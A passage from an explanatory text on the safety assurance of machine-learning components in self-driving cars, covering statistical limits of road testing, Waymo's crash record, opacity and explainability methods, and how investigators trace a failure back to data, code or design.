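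Aviation has a much harder target. A failure that could destroy a large airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to accumulate those hours.

### The 1993 arguments against testing alone

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that engineers can't avoid these enormous test times by combining several less reliable programs. Suppose two teams each write a program that fails once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is in danger only if both fail in the same hour. Testing each program enough to confirm its failure rate is feasible. If the failures are independent, both programs fail together once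 in 10 billion hours, which is better than the target. But engineers can check independence at this level only by observing how often both programs fail together, which takes as much testing as they had hoped to avoid. Experiments had also found that separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different programmers find the same things difficult.

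Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing, and an assessor with no strong prior opinion starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of t/(t + s) that the system will run another s hours without failing, which is one half when s equals t. After a thousand hours without failure, the assessor can therefore give the system about even odds of completing the next thousand, but can have very little confidence about the next million. To claim more, the assessor must start with a strong belief that the system is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that proofs, good development practice or experience with earlier products could justify a belief strong enough for the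 aviation target.

Both arguments apply to hand-written software as much as to neural networks. They help to explain why developers following DO-178C must supply requirements, reviews and coverage instead of a measured failure rate. Learned components are harder to assure because their developers cannot supply much of that evidence either. Showing that a robot taxi is safe is easier because the human death rate is a far easier benchmark than one failure in a billion hours, and injury rates are easier still.

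### Combining a clean record with earlier evidence

*Conservative Bayesian inference* addresses the objection that nobody can justify a complete set of prior beliefs about a new system. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the lowest confidence that any complete set of beliefs consistent with them would allow. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) give an example of an assessor who is 90% confident, before any operation, that the software meets its engineering target and who wants to be 95% confident that it meets a required limit.

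Call the target failure rate e and the less strict limit b. The most sceptical reading of the assessor's 90% is that a good system is only just good, with a failure rate of exactly e. The most sceptical reading of the other 10% is that a bad system is barely over the limit b, since that is the bad system most likely to produce a clean record. After n trials without failure, Bayes' rule gives

confidence = 0.9(1 − e)^n / [0.9(1 − e)^n + 0.1(1 − b)^n]

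Setting this to 95% gives n of about 0.75/(b − e). Let b be the human death rate and let the developers aim for a tenth of it. The fleet then needs about 76 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. (The two figures of 95% differ in meaning. The rule of three controls how often a bad system would pass the test, while the Bayesian figure is a degree of belief about this system.)

The saving comes entirely from starting at 90%. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 300 million miles, slightly more than the rule of three requires. Salako and Muhammad suggest basing the starting figure on independent tests, the rigour of development, and experience with comparable systems, using a formal procedure to turn experts' judgements into probabilities. For a learned component, these kinds of evidence are the hardest to interpret. A good road record can therefore make up for some weakness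 in the evidence about how the software was built, but the method still needs that evidence to set the starting figure.

### Evidence about children

A fleet can collect enough data to show that a system is safe overall but too little to show that it is safe for a particular group. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that the hypothetical braking function misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 children in its path. By the rule of three, that takes 30,000 encounters with children and no misses. If 1 in 20 pedestrians the car meets is a child, the developers must collect about 600,000 pedestrian encounters. If the function misses one child, they need about 950,000.

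Developers who ignored age could stop testing much sooner. After 30,000 pedestrian encounters without a miss, they could claim a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 for pedestrians as a whole. But only 1,500 of those pedestrians would be children, which is only enough to show that the function misses fewer than 1 child in 500. This matters because researchers have found that real detectors miss some groups more often than others.

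The trials must also be independent. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second and a child is in view for five seconds, the 150 pictures show a single encounter and count as one trial. Developers could find children faster by driving past schools, but they would still need 30,000 children. Encounters with groups of children walking to school in daylight are also weak evidence of how the system would handle a child who runs out between parked cars.

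### Waymo's 271 million miles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving project had 55 cars and had logged about 1.3 million miles of automated driving. The project became Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo publishes its crash record on its website. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

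Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below follow from its published differences and percentages.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes predicted for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 |
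| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | about 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 437 |

The human figures come from police crash reports and official mileage estimates. They cover only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, and they exclude freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which a Waymo vehicle hit something or was hit, regardless of fault, unless the vehicle was parked.

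Waymo's analysts had to make some debatable choices. US rules require robotaxi operators to report even slight contact, while human drivers often do not report crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that the federal road safety agency estimates go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to a still large 74% or so. The serious-injury comparison has no such correction, but it is weaker because it rests on a small number of Waymo crashes. That number could rise, because the company marks a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. Chance alone could easily produce 3 crashes when 8 were expected, but could not plausibly produce 3 when 58 were expected.

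Waymo's own researchers designed this comparison and published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The nearest thing to an independent check is *Rise of the machines*, a 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. IIHS researchers read 736 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles and judged which ones an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for driverless Waymos (Claims Journal, *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026). The Waymos had driven about 50 million miles, compared with 222 billion for human drivers in the same areas and years (ConsumerAffairs, *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*). Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, and the rate for human drivers was 4.06 (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less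 often than human drivers*, 2026).

Even if the IIHS researchers had missed half of the reportable crashes, Waymo's rate would be only about 2.6. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. The study is not fully independent, because the crash reports come from the operators and Waymo supplied its mileage voluntarily. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies, which do not have to disclose comparable mileage. Its president, David Harkey, said in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

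Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to Waymo's comparison group. They argue that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo accepts that it compares itself with existing traffic, and says nobody has good figures for the miles driven by sober people alone. The objection weakens the case for crediting the driving software in particular more than it weakens the claim that the cars reduce harm. If excluding drunk drivers and old cars halved the 58 predicted serious crashes, 29 would remain, compared with Waymo's 3.

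Infobae also quotes Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who warns that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases. For example, Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected from the human benchmark. That is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer pedestrians overall than human drivers do, but 7 crashes are far too few to show whether children are as safe around the cars as adults.

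In a September 2026 post, Waymo called its data "unequivocal". That is close to fair for injury crashes in these five cities, but not for the death rate. Although 271 million miles is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, the 275 million figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo decides whether each version of its software is safe enough before releasing it, using a *safety case*, a structured argument supported by evidence. It uses the road record later to check that decision, not to justify the release.

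### When the software or the road changes

A safety record collected over several years covers many versions of the software. Between April and June 2026, Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles. Suppose it had installed a major update in every car at the start of April and another at the end of June. At Waymo's usual rate, the first version would have had about 34 injury crashes, compared with about 190 predicted for human drivers, so three months would be more than enough to show an advantage in injury crashes. But even if there had been no deaths, the rule of three would only put an upper limit on the death rate of 6 per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human rate. The developers would have none of this evidence when they installed the first update.

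Salako and Muhammad warn that their results apply only between significant updates. Other versions of conservative Bayesian inference let an assessor carry over evidence from the old software by assuming that the new software is probably better. That assumption can be reasonable after a small, well-documented change to hand-written code, but after retraining the assessor needs separate evidence for it, because some kinds of error may have become more common.

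The roads can change as well. Waymo notes that its five cities have no appreciable snowfall, but in July 2026 it announced that it would soon begin driverless operation in Denver, where snow is common. Its rate of injury crashes already varies among the five cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Analysts have raised another limit, that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A clean record in Phoenix gives some reason to expect good performance in a similar city, but the rule of three cannot be used to estimate how well the system will cope with snow if it has never driven in it.

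*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), a paper from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, traces this difficulty to the idea of probability. A probability can be measured only if people know the possible outcomes and something about the process that generates them. Counting crashes in Phoenix meets that condition fairly well for future driving in Phoenix. In an unfamiliar setting, somebody has to make a qualitative argument about sensors, roads and road users to show that the process is similar enough. The paper therefore recommends combining such arguments with measurements, and revising both after the system enters service.

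### What a log leaves out

The detail in the records can matter as much as the mileage. Salako and Muhammad examine a monitor that checks each movement the car plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous movement. A coarse log records only that the monitor failed, while a detailed one records which kind of failure occurred. One would expect a cautious assessor to reach a safe conclusion with either log.

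Salako and Muhammad proved four theorems that give the lowest justified confidence with and without knowledge of the failure type. In their scenario, the assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor fails in no more than about 1 in 9 billion decisions. As long as there are no failures, the result is the same whether or not the log records the failure type. The results differ when one failure follows about 900 billion correct decisions and the assessor works out how many more correct decisions it would take to restore 95% confidence.

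| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| That a failure occurred, but not which type | about 10 billion |
| The type, and that neither type can be rarer than 1 in 10^15 | about 10 trillion |
| The type, but with no minimum rate for each type | no number is enough |

Suppose the failure was a danger that the monitor allowed. The assessor may have had no reason to rule out that a good monitor's rare failures are all needless interventions. On that view, a single missed danger shows that this monitor is not a good one, and no later run of successes can change that. The assessor cannot draw this conclusion from the coarse log, because the failure might have been a needless intervention.

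Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles, according to Infobae. If each had such a monitor making ten decisions a second around the clock, the fleet would make 10 billion decisions in about three days and 10 trillion in about eight years. An assessor with the coarse log could restore confidence within days, but might need years of further evidence given the full facts.

These numbers are extremes because they describe the most sceptical assessor the stated beliefs allow. Salako and Muhammad chose the targets for illustration, used no records from real fleets, and did not convert failures per decision into crashes per mile. They do establish that a method can be conservative about the data it receives and still be too optimistic about the data it lacks. They propose that the assessor calculate the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and accept the lowest.

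They also tested what happens when successive decisions are not independent, such as ten decisions a second on the same quiet street. If there is even a little doubt about independence, the lowest justified confidence rises at first as the clean record grows, but eventually falls towards zero. This is because an unreliable monitor can have a very long clean run if easy conditions persist, so beyond some point a longer run may be stronger evidence of easy conditions than of a reliable monitor.

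If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, even a detailed log cannot show whether the braking prevented a crash or was needless. Developers decide which by simulating how the scene would have unfolded without the braking, and the answer depends on how the simulator represents other people's reactions. Salako and Muhammad assume that each case of braking is labelled correctly, so their results leave out this source of error. Simulation also makes it easy to run 275 million miles of virtual driving without a death. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the death rate in the simulator. Developers can apply that bound to real roads only if they can show that virtual pedestrians step out, hesitate and turn back as real ones do.

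## Opacity: what cannot be understood, and whether that rules out assurance

A road record shows how often a system fails but not why, and even the developers may be unable to explain the failures of a learned component. *Opacity* means that people who need to know why a system behaves as it does cannot find out. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) report in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that some researchers would allow critical systems to use only models that people can read.

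The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a more exact definition of opacity in work on scientific computer simulations, and Zednik (2019) applies it to machine learning in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. A system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which Zednik takes to be the steps or states the person could cite to explain the result. Opacity is therefore relative to a person, and different people may need to know different things about the system. *Grounds for trust* (2019) rewrites the definition in terms of whether a person can access and survey the steps that justify a result. The developers of the hypothetical braking function can access the whole network, since they can print out every weight. They still can't survey it, because nobody can follow millions of multiplications from the picture to the score and see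 why the score was low.

### Why people cannot find out

Suppose the car hits a child in a dark coat, and the family asks why it did not brake. If the company knows the answer but refuses to give it, the obstacle is secrecy, which a court can remove by ordering disclosure. If the family then receives thousands of pages of code they cannot read, they lack expertise and can hire an engineer to explain it.

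A system may be too large for any one engineer to understand, even when all of its software can be inspected. Driving software runs on an operating system, which runs on chips, which depend on sensors and cooling, and separate teams build these layers. Some influences on safety don't appear in anyone's design documents. Two cars with identical software could have different accident records because one is yellow and the other is pale grey, which pedestrians notice later. The designers of the braking function had no reason to consider paint. Hand-written software has this problem too, and traceability reduces but does not remove it.

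Learned components add a mismatch between the features a network uses and the concepts people think with. Training keeps any pattern that lowers the error, whether or not people have a word for it, so neither court-ordered disclosure nor a better engineer removes the mismatch. Zednik points out that many networks learn abstract features of their surroundings, but these features don't map neatly onto individual weights. McDermid and colleagues add that a network would remain hard to interpret even if people could inspect it. Some image networks change their answer when somebody adds noise too faint for a person to see, because the noise disturbs features that only the network uses.

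Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that opacity comes from the power of those who control a system over those it affects, not from the technology. He argues that even complexity is a choice, since engineers give firm guarantees for complicated aircraft. This explains secrecy well but is less convincing about the mismatch. Developers chose to use a network, but they are not hiding its workings from themselves. They have the weights and, as Zednik notes, are often the first to ask for explanations.

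Opacity is also different from unpredictability, though the two are easily confused. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists them as separate problems, saying that unpredictability makes it hard to verify a system in advance and that a lack of explanations makes it hard to diagnose a failure afterwards. A system can have either problem without the other. An engineer can predict exactly what a frozen network will do with a given picture by running a copy of it on the same picture, and still have no idea why it does that. An engineer may also understand every line of a hand-written steering program but be unable to predict the outcome of a swerve, because the pedestrian may move in the same direction.

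Opacity does not require randomness, since a frozen network is opaque even though it normally involves no chance. Where software does use random numbers, developers can record them and replay the run. Kroll considers it malpractice not to make a system reproducible when it should be. Reproducibility lets an investigator repeat an error as often as an experiment needs, but it does not explain why the error happens.

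### The argument from opacity

The case against learned software can be stated as two premises: assurance requires knowing why a system behaves as it does, and nobody knows this about a large learned model. If both are true, nobody can assure such a model, so a defender of learned components has to reject at least one of them.

A thought experiment tests the claim that assurance requires knowing why a system acts as it does. Two braking controllers have each met a million pedestrians in the same mild, dry city. Controller A is fully readable. It uses a heat camera and brakes for any upright shape at least 5°C warmer than the background. Controller B is an unreadable neural network that uses an ordinary camera. Controller A failed to brake for 60 people, and Controller B for 15.

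In that city, an assessor should prefer B. Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference, and being able to read A's rule does not help the 45 extra people it missed. If 15 misses in a million is acceptable, the assessor has justified confidence in B without knowing why it works. The premise is therefore false as a general claim.

Suppose a heatwave is coming. The assessor can read A's rule and work out, before any test, that A will start to miss people once the road and walls are nearly as warm as they are. The operator can then take the cars off the road above a certain temperature. B may cope well, since its camera doesn't measure heat, or it may fail because people carry parasols that hide their heads. The assessor can't tell which from B's weights, and has to collect hot-weather footage and count again.

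An assessor who can read A's rule can deduce some of its failures, but can much less often deduce that it will work. The rule describes what the software does with a heat image, but not how frost on the lens changes that image. A therefore needs tests in new conditions too, though its assessor has a better idea of which tests to run. B's assessor has to guess which changes in the world might matter, and the dangerous change may be one that nobody thought of.

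*Beyond transparency* (2025) defends *computational reliabilism*, which rejects the premise that justification requires transparency. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. The signs of reliability lie outside the algorithm, in formal methods, performance measures, the competence of experts and the research culture around them. The paper gives the example of an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals. On the transparency view, access to the algorithm's workings would justify believing the classification, but under reliabilism that belief is unjustified because the algorithm is unreliable.

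Under this definition, an output is justified if the algorithm *is* reliable, but the assessor still has to find out whether it is. For the mild city, the assessor can tell from a million encounters. For the heatwave, the assessor needs other evidence, and knowledge of how the algorithm works is one possible source.

A medical example from McDermid and colleagues shows that models with similar test results can rely on different information. They trained two neural networks to predict when intensive-care patients could come off a ventilator and tested them on 231 patient admissions. One was right 86.5% of the time and the other 87.1%. The team then estimated how much each network relied on each piece of patient data. The slightly less accurate network hardly relied on age, gender or ethnicity and relied more on things a doctor would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. The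 other relied more on age and gender. A hospital with a different mix of patients would want to know this before choosing between them. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the less accurate network is less biased, since a model that ignores such characteristics can still treat groups unfairly, but the comparison gives a regulator better questions to ask.

The premise is easier to defend in a weaker form, which is that assessors need either new tests or some knowledge of what the system's behaviour depends on before they can extend their confidence beyond the tested conditions.

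### What stays open to scrutiny when the weights do not

Kroll challenges the other premise, that nobody knows why a learned model behaves as it does. Somebody built the system for a purpose, chose the data and the measure of success, and decided that the result was fit for use. Those decisions have reasons, and outsiders can demand them. Kroll says they can ask who set the requirements and how, which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them, and how they know that the system meets the requirements in practice. He calls the answers *intensional* understanding, which is understanding a system through its goals and design. *Extensional* understanding comes from measuring its inputs, outputs and effects. If a company deployed a model without any good reason to think it adequate, Kroll would call that malpractice rather than a result of the model's opacity.

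For the braking function, an assessor can ask why the developers accepted a certain number of missed people for each needless stop avoided, and whether anyone labelled children half hidden behind vans. The answers may explain much about why the car tends to miss such children. An assessor who gives up because the model has a million weights overlooks most of this evidence.

But the family wants to know why the network failed to recognise this child. Design records explain only why the developers expected it to recognise children, and their reasons may have been excellent even though it failed here.

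Kroll's own example of a bad model shows that design documents may not be enough to judge a system. A lender's model might learn that well-dressed people repay their loans. He says that reviewers should reject it, because good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. But the reviewers must first discover that the model relies on clothes, and the design documents won't mention this if the developers never noticed it. The reviewers would have to experiment, for instance by changing only the applicant's clothes. Kroll does call for such experiments and audits, so his position holds, but it depends on testing as much as on documents. It supports the conclusion that people can learn enough about a particular system to judge it, provided they examine and test it.

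### What explanation methods supply

Researchers have developed many methods, often called explainable AI, that partly explain why a system produced a given output. A *saliency map* marks the parts of a picture that most affect the output. The simplest version calculates how much the score s would change if each pixel's value x changed slightly (the derivative ∂s/∂x), and brightens the pixels with large derivatives. If the system misses a child and the map is bright over a parked van but dark over the child, developers have a clue about why it missed the child.

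A saliency map is only a clue, because a bright patch over a coat doesn't show whether the colour, outline or texture mattered. The derivative can also mislead. When a score is already close to 1, small changes hardly move it, so essential pixels may look unimportant. Other methods cover up parts of the picture and measure how the score changes, which is more direct but slow. One popular tool, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for dividing winnings fairly among players. It treats the inputs as the players and gives each a share of the model's output.

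A *counterfactual explanation* is a small change to the input that would have produced a different output, such as "the car would have braked if the coat had been lighter". Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, generated three for a ventilator patient. The network had scored continuing ventilation at 0.93, where anything above 0.5 meant continue. In each example, at least five pieces of patient data had to change before the advice flipped. They treat this as a sign of robustness for that patient, but note that one patient is too few to show that the model is robust in general. The change must also be plausible. Invisibly altering a few hundred pixels may flip the braking function's answer, but that would not explain the decision to the child's family.

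*Concept-based methods* start from an idea that people already have. A tester who wonders whether wheelchairs matter to the network collects pictures with and without them, finds the pattern of internal activity that separates the two sets, and measures whether strengthening that pattern raises the score. Jia and colleagues think such methods suit images better than saliency maps do, because they explain the result in human terms. The tester has to think of the concept first, so these methods cannot reveal a feature that nobody has a name for.

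Explanation methods are useful to different people for different reasons. Developers want to improve the next version, so they need to find patterns across many errors, and they can search for the training pictures that most influenced an error. Investigators need to explain a single event, separate its cause from its symptoms, and understand the model as a whole well enough to judge whether the event will happen again. An injured person needs a plain-language explanation of the particular decision in order to challenge it, and needs somebody to justify it. McDermid and colleagues stress that no explanation method can supply the justification. A saliency map may show that the network gave little weight to the child, but people have to judge whether it was reasonable to release such a network.

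Explanations can also do harm. Kroll warns that a system can attach a plausible explanation to a wrong answer, and that people tend to trust answers from machines. Jia and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that an explanation added afterwards must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model completely, nobody would need the model. Researchers also don't agree on how to tell good explanation methods from bad ones. Jia and colleagues note that simple derivative maps passed one set of tests but did not stand out in another.

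Jia and colleagues, at the University of York and a hospital in Bradford, then built part of a safety case for the ventilator network. Explanations provided evidence for deciding which patients to leave out of the training data, for examining robustness, and for showing that the network relied on medically sensible information. Claims about the quality of the data, the correctness of the code and the accuracy of the predictions needed other evidence. The team concluded that explanations are valuable in a safety case but not sufficient to assure safety, and that such a system would often need clinical trials as well.

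Explanations probably help less with a braking function. The ventilator network works from named quantities such as oxygen levels, and doctors could compare its priorities with a published checklist, but there is no such checklist for pixels. A doctor can also overrule the ventilator advice, while a car has to brake before anyone could read an explanation.

### Matching the explanation to the evidence required

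A safety standard may call for a kind of evidence that a popular method cannot produce. In *Output Type Before Quality* (2026), Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, all employees of the chip maker NVIDIA, turned this into a test of whether a method is admissible. They worked through ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, a York guide to assuring machine learning, and derived 19 criteria across seven stages, from hazard identification to incident investigation. One criterion is that the output contains a directed path from an input condition to the hazardous behaviour. They then assessed whether six kinds of method could in principle meet each criterion, regardless of how well they were built.

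Finding the cause of a failure requires distinguishing causation from association. Suppose a braking function fails to detect pedestrians more often when they carry umbrellas. Rain may explain both the umbrellas and a blurred lens, in which case closing the umbrellas would not help. To find the cause, an investigator has to know how many misses Y to expect if somebody *set* the condition X to a value x, written E[Y | do(X = x)]. The investigator can't get that quantity from a list of inputs ranked by importance, but can calculate it from a *structural causal model*, which consists of arrows from causes to effects and an equation for each effect.

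| Kind of method | What it produces | Criteria met | Partly met | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Arrows from causes to effects, with sizes | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | A path of causes and effects | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | A changed input with a different result | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | A ranked list of inputs | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasoning from the driving model | An action, its target and a reason | 3 | 9 | 7 |
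| GradCAM, a type of saliency map | Highlighted areas of the picture | 2 | 3 | 14 |

Priyadershi and colleagues compared two causal methods with four non-causal ones at seven stages, giving each method 2 points for meeting a criterion and 1 for partly meeting it. At each stage, they subtracted the best non-causal score from the best causal score and divided by the maximum possible score. For hazard identification, which has four criteria and therefore a maximum of 8, the structural causal model scored 8 and the best non-causal method scored 3, a gap of 62.5%. The gap was 50% for incident investigation and for data management, and causal methods had no advantage at the other four stages. They count causal methods as necessary wherever the gap is at least 30%, and the same three stages would qualify at any threshold up to 50%. Yet causal models and causal tracing appear at no stage in the two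 surveys they consulted of research on explaining automated driving. SHAP was the most frequent method in one of those surveys, which covered 84 papers.

These scores depend on some contestable choices. Priyadershi and colleagues did the scoring themselves, and they interpreted "cause" in the standards strictly, as setting a condition and observing the effect. They acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. The scores also reflect only the type of output, so a causal model would score just as highly if all its arrows were wrong.

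Researchers tried three of the methods on an NVIDIA driving model, using 1,996 real driving clips and 39 altered versions of each, with disturbances such as added fog, rain and darkness. The causal model found a causal path from only three of the seven kinds of disturbance to changes in the car's planned course, or four with a looser statistical test. When the team tried to identify which disturbance had caused an error from its later effects alone, they were right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% they would have scored by always guessing the most common answer.

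The driving model's written reasoning did not reliably warn of large changes of course. It changed in only 48.4% of the 19,461 disturbed cases with such changes. In one clip, the car was slowly approaching a stop signal when the team altered the brightness. The planned course shifted by 32 metres, but the written reasoning stayed the same. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible influences, and the causal model identified a symptom rather than the cause.

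A much simpler method, comparing the car's course in the clean clips with its course in the disturbed ones, detected all seven disturbances. Priyadershi and colleagues class this comparison as correlational, but it seems to measure a causal effect, since they added the disturbances themselves and kept the rest of each clip the same. An assessor could test the braking function the same way, without understanding its weights, by darkening a thousand pictures of children and counting the extra misses. The count would show how many misses darkness causes, but not whether darkness, the coat or a badly labelled training picture caused the function to miss one particular child.

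## Tracing an error to data, code or design

After a crash, people want to know why the car failed to detect a particular child and what the developers should change. *Error attribution* means identifying which data, code, design decision or operating condition produced a failure. It is often harder for learned software than for hand-written software, because there may be no defect to find and several changes could each have prevented the crash.

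### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers distinguish between three things that people would ordinarily call a mistake. A *failure* occurs when a system visibly stops doing what it should. An *error* is a wrong value or state inside the system that can lead to a failure. A *fault* is the defect that causes the error, such as a broken wire or a mistyped line of code.

If a programmer types "or" instead of "and" in the braking code, the software contains a fault from then on. When the car is moving through a car park at 3 km/h and the score passes the threshold, the program wrongly stores the command "brake fully", which is an error. The car then stops dead, which is the failure. An investigator can work backwards from the failure to the fault, and correcting the word removes the problem.

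Suppose the car hits a child who steps out from behind a parked van at dusk. The log shows that the network's score for the child never rose above 0.62, below the threshold of 0.70. The low score was an error, but the camera and the chip worked correctly, and every weight had the value set in training. There may be no fault in the classical sense, only what ISO 21448 calls a functional insufficiency.

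Some missed pedestrians do result from a classical fault. If the instructions told labellers to mark half-hidden people and the labellers skipped them, the labels depart from their specification, just as the mistyped "or" does. If the instructions never mentioned such people, the labellers did their job and the shortfall is in the instructions.

### Which change would have prevented the failure

A counterfactual definition of cause is more useful for learned software. A dataset, a line of code or a threshold helped to cause the failure if a specific change to it alone would have made the car brake in time. Investigators can often test this by making the change and running the software again.

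In the invented example of the child, lowering the threshold to 0.60 would have been enough. Correcting the labels or adding pictures of children at dusk might also have been enough. If each change works alone, none of them can be singled out as the cause. Other errors may need more than one correction. Suppose a dirty lens and poor labels each took 0.05 off the score. Correcting either one would raise it to 0.67, which is still too low, but correcting both would raise it to 0.72. An investigator who tried one change at a time would wrongly conclude that neither problem contributed to the error.

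The result is a list of possible repairs, and people still have to choose among them. Lowering the threshold is easy, but it would cause needless stops wherever the car drives.

People also choose which alternatives to compare. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school. She had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that its model estimated a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison changes the driver but leaves the situation the same. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time, including whether they keep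 to speed limits. The software may have reacted faster than a person would, but the car may still have been going too fast for a street full of children.

### Testing the candidates

An investigator of the hypothetical crash would first replay the recorded pictures through a copy of the car's software. If the score is 0.62 again, most of the remaining work can be done in a laboratory. If it is 0.80, something went wrong in the car itself, such as a timing problem or an overheated chip.

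Replaying the log can't rule out a camera fault, because the log contains whatever picture the camera sent. To test the camera, the investigator restages the scene and photographs it with both the car's camera and a new one. If the software performs well only on the new camera's pictures, the car's camera is a cause.

Labels, missing data, the training objective and the random seed all affect the score through training, so the investigator has to retrain the network to test any of them. The *random seed* is the number that determines the computer's random choices, including the initial weights and the order of the pictures. The table gives invented results for 20 training runs of each kind.

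| What the developer changes | Average score for the child | Runs in which the car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random seed | 0.63 | 3 of 20 |
| Labels of half-hidden children corrected | 0.74 | 14 of 20 |
| 2,000 pictures of children at dusk added | 0.78 | 17 of 20 |
| Penalty for missing a child doubled | 0.76 | 16 of 20 |

When only the seed changes, the car brakes in three of the twenty runs. A developer who corrected the labels, trained once and saw the car brake could not tell whether the correction or a lucky seed was responsible. Twenty runs of each kind are enough to tell, because chance would rarely raise the count from 3 to 14. The new dusk pictures need a further check, because any 2,000 extra pictures might have helped. The developer can add 2,000 daytime pictures instead and see whether the score rises as much. Doubling the penalty uses the same pictures and labels, so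 it isolates the *training objective*, though it may also raise the scores of shadows and litter bins.

Testing the *threshold* requires no retraining. The investigator compares the logged score with other values of t, then replays ordinary drives to count the extra stops those values would cause. To test *integration*, the investigator runs the raw picture through the image-resizing code used in training and compares the result with the output of the car's own resizing code. If the score rises, the two versions disagree and the network received pictures unlike those it learned from. The investigator also checks whether each module passed its output on in time.

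The last possible cause is a condition outside the ODD. The log may show that the child stepped out ten minutes after sunset, when the developers had designed the function only for daylight. A low score in the dark is then weak evidence of how good the training was. The investigator would want to know why nothing had switched the function off or slowed the car down.

### From the missed child back to the training pictures

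These experiments are possible only if the developers can reconstruct the original training. *Data lineage* extends traceability to the data. It is a record of the exact pictures, labels, code, settings and seed that produced a model, including which drive each picture came from and which person or tool applied each label. Developers usually store a *hash* of each version of the dataset, a short fingerprint computed from its contents that changes if somebody changes even one label.

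Even with complete lineage, a second training run may not give identical weights. Chips that add many numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding. This is another reason to compare groups of runs. Lineage can answer some questions without any training. If a search finds only 12 pictures of a half-hidden child at dusk among a million, too few such examples becomes the leading explanation for the error.

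Finding which existing training pictures lowered the child's score is harder. The direct method is to remove one picture, retrain, and see whether the score changes. Doing this for a million pictures at one day per run would take about 2,700 years. The method can also mislead, because removing one of 50 nearly identical pictures may not change the score even when the 50 together affect it a great deal.

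*Influence functions*, a tool from statistics, estimate the effect of removing a picture without retraining. Training looks for weights w that minimise the average penalty L over n pictures. At that minimum, the slope of the average penalty is zero. Suppose a developer now gives one training picture z a little extra importance, ε. This adds a slope of ε∇L(z), where ∇L(z) lists how the penalty on z changes with each weight. To bring the slope back to zero, the weights have to move by −εH⁻¹∇L(z). H is the curvature of the average penalty, which measures how firmly the data as a whole hold the weights in place. Multiplying that movement by the slope of the penalty on the missed child's picture x gives the influence of z on x, per unit of ε:

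I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

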